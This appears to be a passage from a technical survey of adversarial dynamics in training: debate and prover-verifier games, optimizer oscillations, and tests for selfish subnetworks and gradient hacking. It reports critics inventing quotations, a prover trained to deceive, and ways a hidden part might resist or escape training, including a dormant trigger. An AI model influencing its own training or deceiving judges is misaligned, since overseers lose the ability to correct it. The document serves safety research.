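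The critic also needed limits, because in early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms, which swayed the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. Limiting it to 150 words or fewer prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation by default, and note that a word limit also keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. In preliminary tests, using a frozen critic was no better than using none.

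Other experiments examined when debate helps a judge, without training the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with letting the judge hear only the model that wrote the answer. On code and logic problems, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

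People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings. However, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used 68 generated dialogues about detective mysteries and found that manipulative rhetoric could sway the people judging them, so a lie may win even if it is easy to refute in principle.

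### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which one large model played two provers. The "helpful" prover earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and the "sneaky" prover for solutions that were wrong and convincing. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and then trained the provers against it.

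The sneaky prover's objective opposes the verifier's, while the helpful prover and the verifier both do well when the verifier accepts a correct solution. Unlike debate, this method needs problems with known answers, because both the rewards and the verifier's training depend on them.

Over several rounds of training on grade-school mathematics, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, so text that was easier for a small model to check was easier for people too. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training had also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

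Training for legibility reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the earlier model was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by training for the two goals separately. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check.

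In Kim and Lee's test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, its translated solutions were right for 56.9%, and a model trained with the ordinary game got only 22.3%. They acknowledge that the ordinary version may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. The experiment is evidence that rewriting can preserve accuracy, but it doesn't yet show that rewriting makes solutions easier for people to check, because they didn't ask people to check the translations.

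### Which premises the experiments test

The results support the premise that optimizing for a grade finds the grader's errors, but they don't show that any of these models aimed at the grade. A solver that impersonates the judge might be aiming for a high score, or training might have strengthened a habit that scored well. Turner's distinction between the two remains untested here.

The experiments provide only partial evidence on whether a grader can be secure. A weak frozen judge stayed useful when there was a critic and a word limit, but this was on mathematics problems, which have correct answers. Kenton and colleagues found no clear cycling when they played earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other. But an adversary trained outside the original contest might still win, as happened in Go, and a far more capable actor would be a much harder test. The results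 also don't show how debate training would work on questions of value or judgment.

Byrnes's proposal for honest communication is also untested. In one experiment, blocking one training signal from the layers it shared with another improved agents that play video games, but the experiment measured how well the agents played and did not test their honesty.

Turner's preferred alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. As long as the grader is accurate, this agent could behave identically to one that values high grades. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to find plans that the grader overrates and see which agent pursues them.

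## Which signs appear without any opposed objectives

Systems with opposed objectives can show rotating updates, cycling, lost variety, exploited errors and gains by one component that harm another. Training on a single loss can also produce most of these signs, so those signs don't prove conflict in an ordinary network. Large steps, noisy gradients and momentum all make parameters oscillate, and two circuits can displace each other while lowering the same loss.

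### Steps that are too large

Gradient descent can oscillate even with only one parameter. Suppose the loss is 10x². Its slope is 20x, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 20. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 20η. With η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so x goes from 1 to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, and the loss falls. With η = 0.1 the factor is −1, so x alternates between 1 and −1 forever. With η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and the loss grows by 44% per step. In general, gradient descent on a quadratic diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η.

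A network's loss has different curvature in different directions, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is called the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using all the data in every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. The sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value, although one might expect successful training to keep it below. They named this regime the edge of stability.

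In one run, a small network learned to classify 5,000 photographs with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the parameters swung back and forth along the sharpest direction in growing jumps, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises.

A quadratic can't explain this recovery, because its curvature never changes. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work showing that the oscillation lowers the sharpness. In the loss ½sx², for example, the parameter s sets the curvature in x. If x jumps between 1 and −1, the slope in x is sx, which averages zero. The slope in s is ½x², which is 0.5 at both points, so every step lowers s. In a network, when the sharpness rises past the threshold, the oscillation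 grows and pushes the sharpness back down, and then the oscillation shrinks. The two quantities rise and fall like populations of predators and prey, although every parameter is trained on the same loss.

A central flow is a smooth curve that follows the average path of the oscillating parameters. The loss along this curve falls steadily even while the measured loss goes up and down. The derivation is informal and covers only training on all the data at once, but the curves closely matched the paths of several kinds of network. Researchers still disagree about the best model of the oscillation. *Rod Flow* (2026) derives the central flow as an approximation to its own equations, while *Edge Flow* (2026) reports tests in which the sharpness under Rod Flow drifted well past the threshold.

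Smaller steps should stop an oscillation of this kind, whereas in the xy game they only slow the outward drift. But one reduction may not be enough. When the 2021 experiments cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold. Steps small enough to avoid the threshold altogether can lengthen training (in one comparison, from 1,000 steps to 3,700). The period of the oscillation is a clue that takes less computation to check. At the edge of stability, the parameters reverse direction at nearly every step, while a cycle of the xy game takes about 63 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

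### Noise and momentum

Random batches can also make parameters circulate slowly. Suppose two parameters have curvatures of 1 and 9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the noise tends to raise or lower both parameters together. After a push from the minimum to (1, 1), the parameters step to (0.9, 0.1) and then (0.81, 0.01), because the second parameter returns much faster. They move out along the diagonal and return close to the horizontal axis, which makes a clockwise loop. A push to (−1, −1) also makes a clockwise loop, so the loops don't cancel. There would be no loop if the noise pushed only along the directions of greatest and least curvature.

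In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) argue that training can lead a deep network's parameters to move in loops instead of settling at a point. They found that nearly all the gradient noise was confined to about 1% of the possible directions. They then trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded its parameters after each pass. The frequency spectrum of the parameters' movement had extra strength at low frequencies, whereas purely random movement would have given a flat spectrum. The parameters also remained correlated over long periods.

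The evidence for closed loops is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The spectrum had no sharp peaks, and a slow drift could also produce low frequencies and long correlations. The proof assumes that the part of the motion that doesn't lower the long-run objective has no sources or sinks. In the clearest picture of a limit cycle, Chaudhari and Soatto added the rotating force by hand instead of deriving it from a network's noise.

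Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) measured oscillation in a much larger network in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*. They took a ResNet-18 image classifier already trained on ImageNet and continued training it with momentum. They plotted the network's position against its velocity along two directions in parameter space. Both plots showed noisy clockwise rotation, at different rates.

A ball rolling in a bowl would give the same picture, because it moves fastest at the bottom and stops for an instant at each side. This rotation needs only one parameter and its velocity, while the rotation in a GAN links the parameters of two networks. The parameters should oscillate along every direction with a curvature above about 26, according to Kunin and colleagues' formula with their default settings and no weight decay.

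Kunin and colleagues also dispute the limit cycles. A real network oscillates in many directions at unrelated rates, so they expect its path to fill a surface without closing into a loop. Their theory treats the loss as quadratic near the end of training and assumes that the noise is aligned with the curvature, which would rule out the loops in the example with two pushes. In both papers, a network can keep moving long after its performance has stopped improving. The 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* also reports that circulating currents can persist after the loss has settled.

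### Updates that follow no single loss

With exact gradients, no momentum and very small steps, a network trained on one loss doesn't have parameters that rotate near a minimum. Some common training methods would still make them rotate, even with no momentum and very small steps, because the average update is not the gradient of any function.

Temporal difference learning can produce rotation without any opposed objectives. A critic's target includes its own value estimate for the next state, but the update treats that target as fixed. Suppose an agent visits states A, B and C in an endless loop, with a separate value estimate for each and a discount factor of 0.9. The estimate for B affects the update for A, but the estimate for A has no direct effect on the update for B. The Jacobian is therefore asymmetric, with rows (1, −0.9, 0), (0, 1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0.1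 and about 1.45 ± 0.78i, so part of the error rotates as it shrinks.

One could treat each rating as a component with its own prediction loss. These losses differ, but they aren't opposed, because they all reach zero at the same solution. Complex eigenvalues can therefore show that an update doesn't follow a single loss, but they don't show that any part of the system gains from another part's failure.

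*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) explains that the rotation disappears if the agent makes each move as often as its reverse, because the average update is then an exact gradient. Otherwise, for ratings that are linear in the parameters, the average update combines a gradient with an antisymmetric part. Learning still converges in the linear case under standard conditions, but it can diverge with a neural network. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) describes a critic and its target network as a two-player game. The target network only has to follow the critic, so this description doesn't imply opposed objectives either.

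Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the usual policy-gradient update has a similar problem. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy to raise its discounted return. The exact gradient discounts later decisions as well as later rewards, but most implementations leave out the discount on decisions. Suppose an agent continues with probability p and, if it continues, presses a button with probability q for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return is 0.9pq. The usual update adjusts p as if to raise 0.9pq, but adjusts q as if to raise pq.

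Consider two choices, each with a probability set by a logistic function of its own parameter. When both probabilities are 0.5, the second parameter affects the first one's update at a rate of 0.056, and the first affects the second one's update at a rate of 0.0625. The update isn't a gradient, because these rates differ, even though both parameters help to earn the same reward. It doesn't rotate, because the two effects have the same sign.

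The usual update can even make a policy as bad as possible. In another example by Nota and Thomas, one parameter sets the probability of choosing action 1 in two successive states. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and in the second it gives a reward of −2 followed later by 100. Action 2 gives the same rewards with the signs reversed. With a discount factor of 0, the update counts the −2 but not the later 100, and the −2 outweighs the 1. Training therefore moves the policy toward always choosing action 2, which gives the worst possible return with or without discounting. The objective gets worse throughout training, but there is only one parameter, so no other part of the policy can be benefiting.

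A discount factor of 0 is extreme, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Still, Nota and Thomas reviewed eight papers behind popular algorithms and found that all the implementations left out the extra discount, but only one paper acknowledged this.

Supervised training can also deliberately use updates that are not the gradient of any loss. *Beyond scalar losses* (2026) edited the gradients of a network that labels the parts of an image, to make its predicted probabilities more accurate. The resulting updates had an antisymmetric part, but it was too small to cause orbiting.

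### What Adam does to the Jacobian

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's slope and squared slope, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. In effect, each parameter gets its own learning rate, and scaling the rows of the Hessian by these rates can make it asymmetric. For the loss x² + y² + xy, the Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If Adam divides the slope in y by 4, the second row becomes (0.25, 0.5) and the matrix is no longer symmetric. Its eigenvalues, about 2.15 and 0.35, are still real. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) splits the scaling between the rows and columns, which makes the matrix symmetric again. An experimenter who skips this correction could mistake unequal learning rates for separate objectives.

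The correction doesn't remove every effect of Adam. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) shows that without the averaging, Adam follows only the sign of each slope. With the loss x² and a step size of 0.1, a parameter at 0.05 would then alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer* (Bock and Weiß, 2022) proved that the full method also has two-step cycles on quadratic losses, whatever its settings, although training may not end up in one. Adam also has its own edge of stability. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), the sharpness, adjusted for the separate learning rates, settled near 38/η.

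Adam's updates can be written in a minimax form. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) holds the per-parameter learning rates fixed and writes the updates as steps on one function of the parameters and the momentum. Apart from terms that link the two, the steps decrease the function in the parameters and increase it in the momentum. The network still has only one loss, so a minimax formula alone is not evidence of opposed objectives.

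### Circuits that displace each other

The closest match to the popular picture of a selfish subnetwork comes from grokking. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 lists of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The task was to output the product of three of the numbers, but the training data didn't specify which three. The network soon got every training example right, while its accuracy on new examples stayed at chance. Much later, that accuracy jumped to 100%.

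At that point, a small subnetwork began to determine the network's answers. In five runs, it ended up with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. The parameters of these units were no larger than those of other units until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while nearly all the others shrank toward zero. Afterwards, the subnetwork alone reproduced the whole network's answers, while the remaining units did so less and less well.

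The loss included weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, and a few large units could solve the task with a lower total penalty than many small ones. From outside, this looked like a minority growing at the expense of the majority. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that this pressure toward smaller parameters is the general cause of such shifts. In their account, a memorizing circuit needs larger parameters as the dataset grows, while a general one doesn't. The network memorizes first because that is faster to learn, then shifts to the general circuit, which gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters.

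This account predicted that the change could reverse. When Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the general solution and trained it further on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorizing and its accuracy on new examples fell sharply. The network got worse at what its designers cared about because memorizing now gave the lower loss.

Other researchers doubt that grokking always involves two such circuits. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces the delayed jump in a linear model that can't memorize its data, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) cites a case of grokking without weight decay. These results weaken the competition account as a general theory, but they don't suggest opposed objectives.

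Circuits can also help their replacements, or depend on them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples, one from the same class. The model could copy the label of the matching example, which is called in-context learning, or it could use the label it had learned for the character during training and select it from the two shown. To see which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels. In-context learning dominated at first, but the strategy based on memory later replaced it.

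The two strategies competed in the first layer, whose attention heads changed roles during the switch, but they shared the second layer almost unchanged. The network learned slowly on data that required in-context learning, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from a network that had already switched to memory, so the strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning had also helped it develop.

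Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with gradient descent on a single loss that penalized using both strategies at once. As the faster strategy formed, the slower one briefly got worse, and the same dip appeared in the transformer. Improving one circuit can therefore make another worse, even when both are trained to reduce the same loss.

### Telling the cases apart

Collapse and exploitation can also appear without two opposed learners. Image generators can collapse without a discriminator, and policies trained inside a frozen world model can exploit that model. The table pairs each sign with an observation that would help distinguish cases with opposed objectives from cases without them.

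| Sign | Systems with opposed objectives | Cases without opposed objectives | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | GANs | Noisy batches, momentum, temporal difference learning | Use all the data, tiny steps and no momentum. If rotation remains, the updates follow no single loss, and the objectives themselves must show whether they are opposed. |
| Cycling | GANs that move from cluster to cluster, self-play in rock-paper-scissors | The edge of stability, Adam's two-step cycles | Shrink the steps, then freeze one component. Cycles caused by step size stop after the first change, and cycles caused by a changing opponent stop after the second. |
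| Collapse | GANs | Flow models trained on KL divergence, one-step consistency models | Save versions during training. Opposition is more likely if lost kinds of output return and vanish again, and if freezing the discriminator stops this. |
| Exploitation | Curious agents with a television, adversaries trained against KataGo | Policies trained inside a frozen world model | Check whether the exploiting part can raise its score without raising the other part's loss. If it can, the objectives are not exactly opposed. |
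| One side's gain as the other's loss | Curious agents and their predictors, two-player self-play | Circuits in grokking, strategies for in-context learning | Track the total loss, including weight decay, over small steps on all the data. If it falls throughout the takeover, a shared loss is enough to explain it. |

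## Testing an ordinary network for parts that work against the whole

The engineered systems don't establish that ordinary networks are free of internal conflict. The argument would be that components with opposed objectives leave recognizable signs, and ordinary networks don't show those signs, so they contain no selfish subnetworks. Both premises are weaker than they look, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both were true.

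Opposed objectives don't always produce signs of conflict. For example, the losses a² − b² and b² − a² are exactly opposed but cause no rotation. Ordinary networks can also show such signs, since large optimization steps make their parameters oscillate and circuits displace one another during grokking.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a selfish subnetwork would leave the same signs as a component with its own loss. A GAN's discriminator has its own loss because an engineer wrote one. In an ordinary network, training adjusts every parameter to lower the shared loss, including any in a selfish subnetwork.

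### A test that can only come out negative

This gap matters most for rotation. In the chase between x and y, the game Jacobian has rows (2, −2) and (2, −2). If training instead adjusts both parameters to lower (x − y)², the rows are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so the matrix is symmetric. Both cases use the same formula, and only the training rule for y differs.

Under plain gradient descent on one loss, the Jacobian of the gradient is the Hessian, which is symmetric whatever the network computes. A rotation test with exact gradients, tiny steps and no momentum would therefore come out negative even if one part of the network sabotaged the rest. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that selfish subnetworks existed should not change that estimate after a negative result.

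### Where rotation could mean something

AI safety researchers call it gradient hacking when a network, or part of one, influences its own training updates in favor of something other than a low loss. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* sorts the possibilities by what happens to the loss. Training may converge to a local minimum that happens to preserve the gradient hacker. Training may also fail to converge to a minimum, for example because of rounding errors. Or the loss may change during training because the model affects its own data.

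The rotation test can't detect or rule out a hacker at a local minimum. In the other cases, the updates may not follow the gradient of a single fixed loss, so the test's result is not certain in advance. But rotation in those cases can also have harmless causes.

A model's predictions can change the outcomes it is trained to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes this with a "distribution map" from the model's parameters to the data that result. Suppose a model makes two forecasts, x and y, and people react to them so that the first outcome is 5 + 0.5y and the second is 5 − 0.5x. Each training step treats the latest outcomes as fixed and lowers the sum of the squared errors. The Jacobian of the gradient has rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) and eigenvalues 2 ± i, so with small steps the forecasts spiral in to x = 6 and y = 2, where both are exactly right. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative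 Prediction* (2020) calls such a point performatively stable, because the model is optimal for the data it produces. The rotation comes from people's reactions, and neither forecast benefits from the other's errors.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because temporal difference learning and the usual policy-gradient update can have asymmetric Jacobians without any conflict. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* shows that, for linear value estimates, the asymmetry in temporal difference learning doesn't reduce the update's progress toward the solution. An exact policy gradient does have a symmetric Jacobian, even though the policy affects its own data, because it is the gradient of a single function, the expected return.

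An experimenter could rule out some of these causes. In Nota and Thomas's two-choice example, the asymmetry is proportional to 1 − γ, so it disappears when the discount factor γ is 1. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) points out that a reversible policy, which makes each move as often as its reverse, is easy to arrange in navigation tasks where the agent can undo its moves. Rotation that remained after both changes would be worth investigating, though it wouldn't show which part of the network was responsible.

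### Would gradient descent dismantle a selfish part?

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that training would quickly remove a part that works against the rest of an ordinary network. Suppose a part H makes another part X give wrong answers. The next training step changes every parameter on the path from H to the loss. It weakens H's internal calculation, its inputs and its connections to X, and makes X less sensitive to H.

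H can't trade a higher loss now for a lower one later, because each training step depends only on the current gradient. Causing a huge loss whenever training altered H wouldn't protect it either, because the gradient wouldn't reflect the coming jump. Gradient descent would trigger the jump and then train away the damage.

Other training methods are easier for a selfish part to exploit than gradient descent. A genetic algorithm makes many random changes at once and keeps them if the total improves. If a mutation lowers one error by 3 and raises another by 1, both effects survive, whereas gradient descent can correct the harmful one separately. Something like a selfish part did arise in Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules and scored their worth. The rules could edit the record used to assign credit, and one earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its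 name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

The t haplotype also exploits a loophole in how sperm are made. Recombination, which reshuffles genes between generations, normally limits such cheating by breaking up combinations like the poison and antidote. Gradient descent has no recombination, but it computes a separate slope for each parameter, which partly serves the same purpose. The comparison with meiotic drive still suggests looking for selfish parts where backpropagation doesn't reach, and where the rest of the network depends on a part so heavily that disturbing it raises the loss.

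A small example shows the limits of that second kind of protection. Suppose one part of a network adds p to the output, another subtracts a, and the loss is (p − a)². At p = a = 1, the loss and both slopes are zero, so training leaves the pair in place, and removing either part alone raises the loss to 1. But the pair has no effect on the output, and even slight weight decay would shrink both parameters to zero. The same limit applies to two identical copies of a circuit. If small changes to either copy alone never alter the output while the copies agree, then changing both in the same way doesn't alter it either.

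### Attempts to build one

In *a toy model of gradient hacking*, gradient descent favors the worse of two sub-models. Suppose the good sub-model has zero loss and makes up a share w of the mixture. The bad sub-model has access to w, and its loss rises with w. For example, its loss could be 0.2/(1 − w) − 0.1, which is 0.1 at w = 0, 0.3 at w = 0.5 and 1.9 at w = 0.9. The total loss is this loss multiplied by the bad sub-model's share, 1 − w, which gives 0.1 + 0.1w. Training therefore lowers w to zero and ends with a loss of 0.1, although the good sub-model alone would have a loss of zero.

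This assumes that training doesn't change the inside of the bad sub-model. The total loss can be written as 0.1 + δw, where δ measures how strongly the bad sub-model reacts to its rival. At δ = −0.1 it doesn't react at all, and its own loss is always 0.1. Suppose training also adjusts δ, at the same rate as w and no lower than −0.1. If δ starts at 0.1 and w at 0.5, δ soon falls below zero, and w then rises to 1. If w starts at 0.05 instead, it reaches zero first and the bad sub-model wins, so training doesn't always remove the reaction in time.

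The model also assumes that the sub-models' losses add up in proportion to their shares. A reader pointed out that if one sub-model's predictions are 1 too low and the other's are 1 too high, their average is exactly right. The model's author agreed that it doesn't apply to such tasks, but tentatively suggested that it might roughly describe large networks on complex tasks.

In *Challenge*, Larsen and Kwa (2023) asked readers to construct a gradient hacker or prove that none can exist. Their definition requires a network that takes its own parameters as input and computes the gradient of its own loss internally. Training from any nearby starting point must also return it to the same parameters, even though better ones exist. One reader suggested computing the gradient in a layer that isn't connected to the output. Larsen objected that this was cheating, and another reader noted that the unconnected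 parameters could drift without affecting the loss, so training wouldn't restore them. The replies contain neither an accepted example nor a proof.

According to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, further training can undo even the resistance that researchers deliberately build into a language model's parameters. Those researchers control the data and the training method, while a gradient hacker would control only the model's internal activity and outputs. This is also reasonable evidence that resistance to training is hard to achieve, though current methods may fail partly because they are immature.

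Practical training also differs from ideal gradient descent in ways that might let a part that works against the whole survive. Engineers often clip large gradients, which limits how far a parameter can move in one step. A parameter at 100 that can move by at most 0.001 per step needs 100,000 steps to reach zero. The loss might also be almost flat around the part's parameters, or an operation might block gradients from reaching them. Conjecture notes that engineers could find most such cases without understanding what the network computes. The exception is a part whose effects on different examples in a batch cancel out, which would be difficult to detect.

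*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a layer added to a network to defend against malicious retraining. The layer blocks gradients for prohibited inputs and lets other gradients through. The paper shows how people can design such a layer, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

### Freezing, swapping, retraining and removing

A more useful test would be to intervene on a part and measure the loss. The table gives the expected results of four such tests, assuming the part's effect is large enough to measure.

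| Test | GAN | Cooperative network | Network with a selfish part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the part and train the rest | The trained network's loss falls and the frozen one's rises | The shared loss falls or stays level | The shared loss falls, then rises when the part resumes training |
| Swap in the part's version from an earlier checkpoint | An old discriminator usually misses the current generator's fakes, so the generator's loss falls | The shared loss stays level or rises | The shared loss falls if the old version predates the selfish behavior |
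| Reset the part and retrain it alone | A new discriminator may find faults that the old one missed | The part relearns its job, though perhaps less well | The new part achieves a lower shared loss than the old one |
| Remove the part and let the rest adapt | Without a discriminator, the generator has no loss to train on | The shared loss ends level or higher | The shared loss ends lower, although ordinary training had kept the part |

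Freezing works well on GANs because both objectives are known. In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) freeze the generator and train a copy of the discriminator against it, then freeze the discriminator and train a copy of the generator against it. The difference between the GAN objective's values after these two steps is the duality gap, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. With networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated data, so it would be at least 0.22 for the generator that made only cats. In experiments with 8, 20 and 25 clusters, the gap fell to zero when training succeeded and swung widely when the generator jumped between clusters.

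In a single-loss network, freezing a layer can have large effects unrelated to conflict. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) froze one layer of a two-layer transformer for its first 1,000 training steps. The model normally learned a hard addition task after 19,500 steps. It needed 33,500 steps with the output layer frozen but only 11,500 with the input layer frozen, as if the input layer had been slowing learning. With a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed learning, so one run is not enough for this test.

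Swapping has a clearer baseline. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset single layers of trained image classifiers to their values before training. Resetting one block of a 152-layer network raised its error on CIFAR-10 from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. In a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the error rose from 34.74% to 38.54%. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that rewinding the final layers had little effect even on mislabeled examples that the network had memorized. Swapping a part therefore often makes little or no difference, and only a clear drop in the training loss would be suspicious.

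Retraining part of a network can fail because its parts have adapted to each other. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) froze the lower layers of an eight-layer image network and retrained the upper ones from scratch on the same task. The network did as well as before when only the lowest layer was frozen, but worse when it was split in the middle, because the upper layers couldn't relearn their side of the adaptation without the lower layers training too.

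Training a part on its own can mislead in the opposite direction. *Stimulative Training of Residual Networks* (2022) found that subnetworks taken from a jointly trained image classifier were much less accurate than the same subnetworks trained individually, and called this "loafing". Ordinary training never requires a subnetwork to work alone, so this gap need not mean that the parts neglect the common task. When training also included the subnetworks' own performance, they became more accurate than the individually trained ones. *DRESS* (2022) trained five subnetworks of an image classifier together and found that their gradients always had positive cosine similarity, so a small step down one subnetwork's gradient also helped the others.

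### A removal test with invented numbers

Removing a part is the test closest to the definition of a selfish subnetwork, but it needs a further step. This table gives invented numbers for three networks, each with a suspicious part P and a training loss of 0.40.

| Stage | P is useful | P is left over from a poor local minimum | P is selfish and can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
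| P removed, nothing retrained | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rest retrained without P | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P restored at a tenth of its strength, everything trained | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The jump to 0.90 gives no information, because the rest of the network has adapted to P in all three cases. Retraining without P shows whether the network could do better without it. The experimenter should also give the intact network the same amount of extra training and repeat the test on randomly chosen parts of the same size. Otherwise the fall to 0.25 might not be due to P.

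Only the last stage distinguishes a selfish part that can spread from a leftover one. If P grows back and the loss climbs from about 0.25 to 0.40, training has strengthened P while making the network worse. With exact gradients, sufficiently small steps and a fixed loss, the loss can't rise. An experimenter who sees this rise should therefore check for large steps, noisy batches or data that the model influences.

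The leftover also persists when removing it would lower the loss, so persistence alone is too broad a criterion. Any poor local minimum contains something that a better solution would not have. The toy model suggests also varying how much influence P's rivals have and measuring P's errors. If P's errors increase whenever a rival gains influence, P's behavior helps keep P in place.

None of these tests would find a harmful part that stays inactive throughout training. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a hypothetical digit classifier that also checks its input for the solution to a famous code-breaking problem and does something disastrous if the solution is there. The training images never contain the solution, so removing this part would not change the training loss.

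### Conflict at balance

A conflict may also be hard to see because neither side can gain any more. In an ideal GAN at equilibrium, both networks have stopped changing, although their objectives are still opposed. An adversary that the encoder has learned to defeat can look the same as one with no information left to find, so the attackers trained on frozen encoders helped distinguish the two cases.

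A GAN that looks stable may not be at equilibrium. Grnarova and colleagues trained one whose generator produced a single class of handwritten digit and never switched to another. The duality gap stayed flat, but because it was above zero, it still revealed the problem. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) warns that the estimate isn't always this reliable. The search for a better opponent starts from the current one and may get stuck there, which makes a collapsed GAN look as though it had converged.

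Biologists sometimes discover suppressed conflicts by crossing populations. P elements are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the fruit fly genome. They spread through wild flies after biologists had collected the main laboratory strains, and wild flies evolved ways to silence them. Crosses between wild and laboratory flies produced sterile offspring because the laboratory strains lacked this defense.

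The nearest equivalent in a network is to combine parts from different checkpoints or training runs, in case one lacks whatever suppresses a selfish part in the other. But these hybrids often fail for reasons unrelated to conflict. In a small digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that resetting any one layer above the first to its starting values did little harm, but giving it new random values of the same kind reduced accuracy to chance. The other layers had adapted to that layer's original starting values.

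### Experiments on ordinary networks

No published experiment appears to have searched an ordinary trained network for a selfish subnetwork, with these four tests or any others. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* likewise says that convincing empirical evidence about gradient hacking is lacking. The absence of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The theoretical case against selfish subnetworks is stronger, at least for networks trained by near-ideal gradient descent on data they can't influence.

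*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) trained a network on colored digits, where color gave a shortcut to the right label. The researchers then retrained only the last layer to identify either the digit or the color. The retrained layer used three of its 32 input neurons for digits and one for color. This method can find a candidate part to test, but training presumably kept the color neuron because it lowered the loss.

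*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) found a group of neurons that changed much less than the rest as a four-legged robot learned several behaviors in turn. The group grew early in training and then leveled off. A robot that learned only to walk didn't show this pattern. The study's explanation is that the stable neurons represent the robot's body, which every behavior needs. A subnetwork can therefore grow and persist because it helps the whole network.
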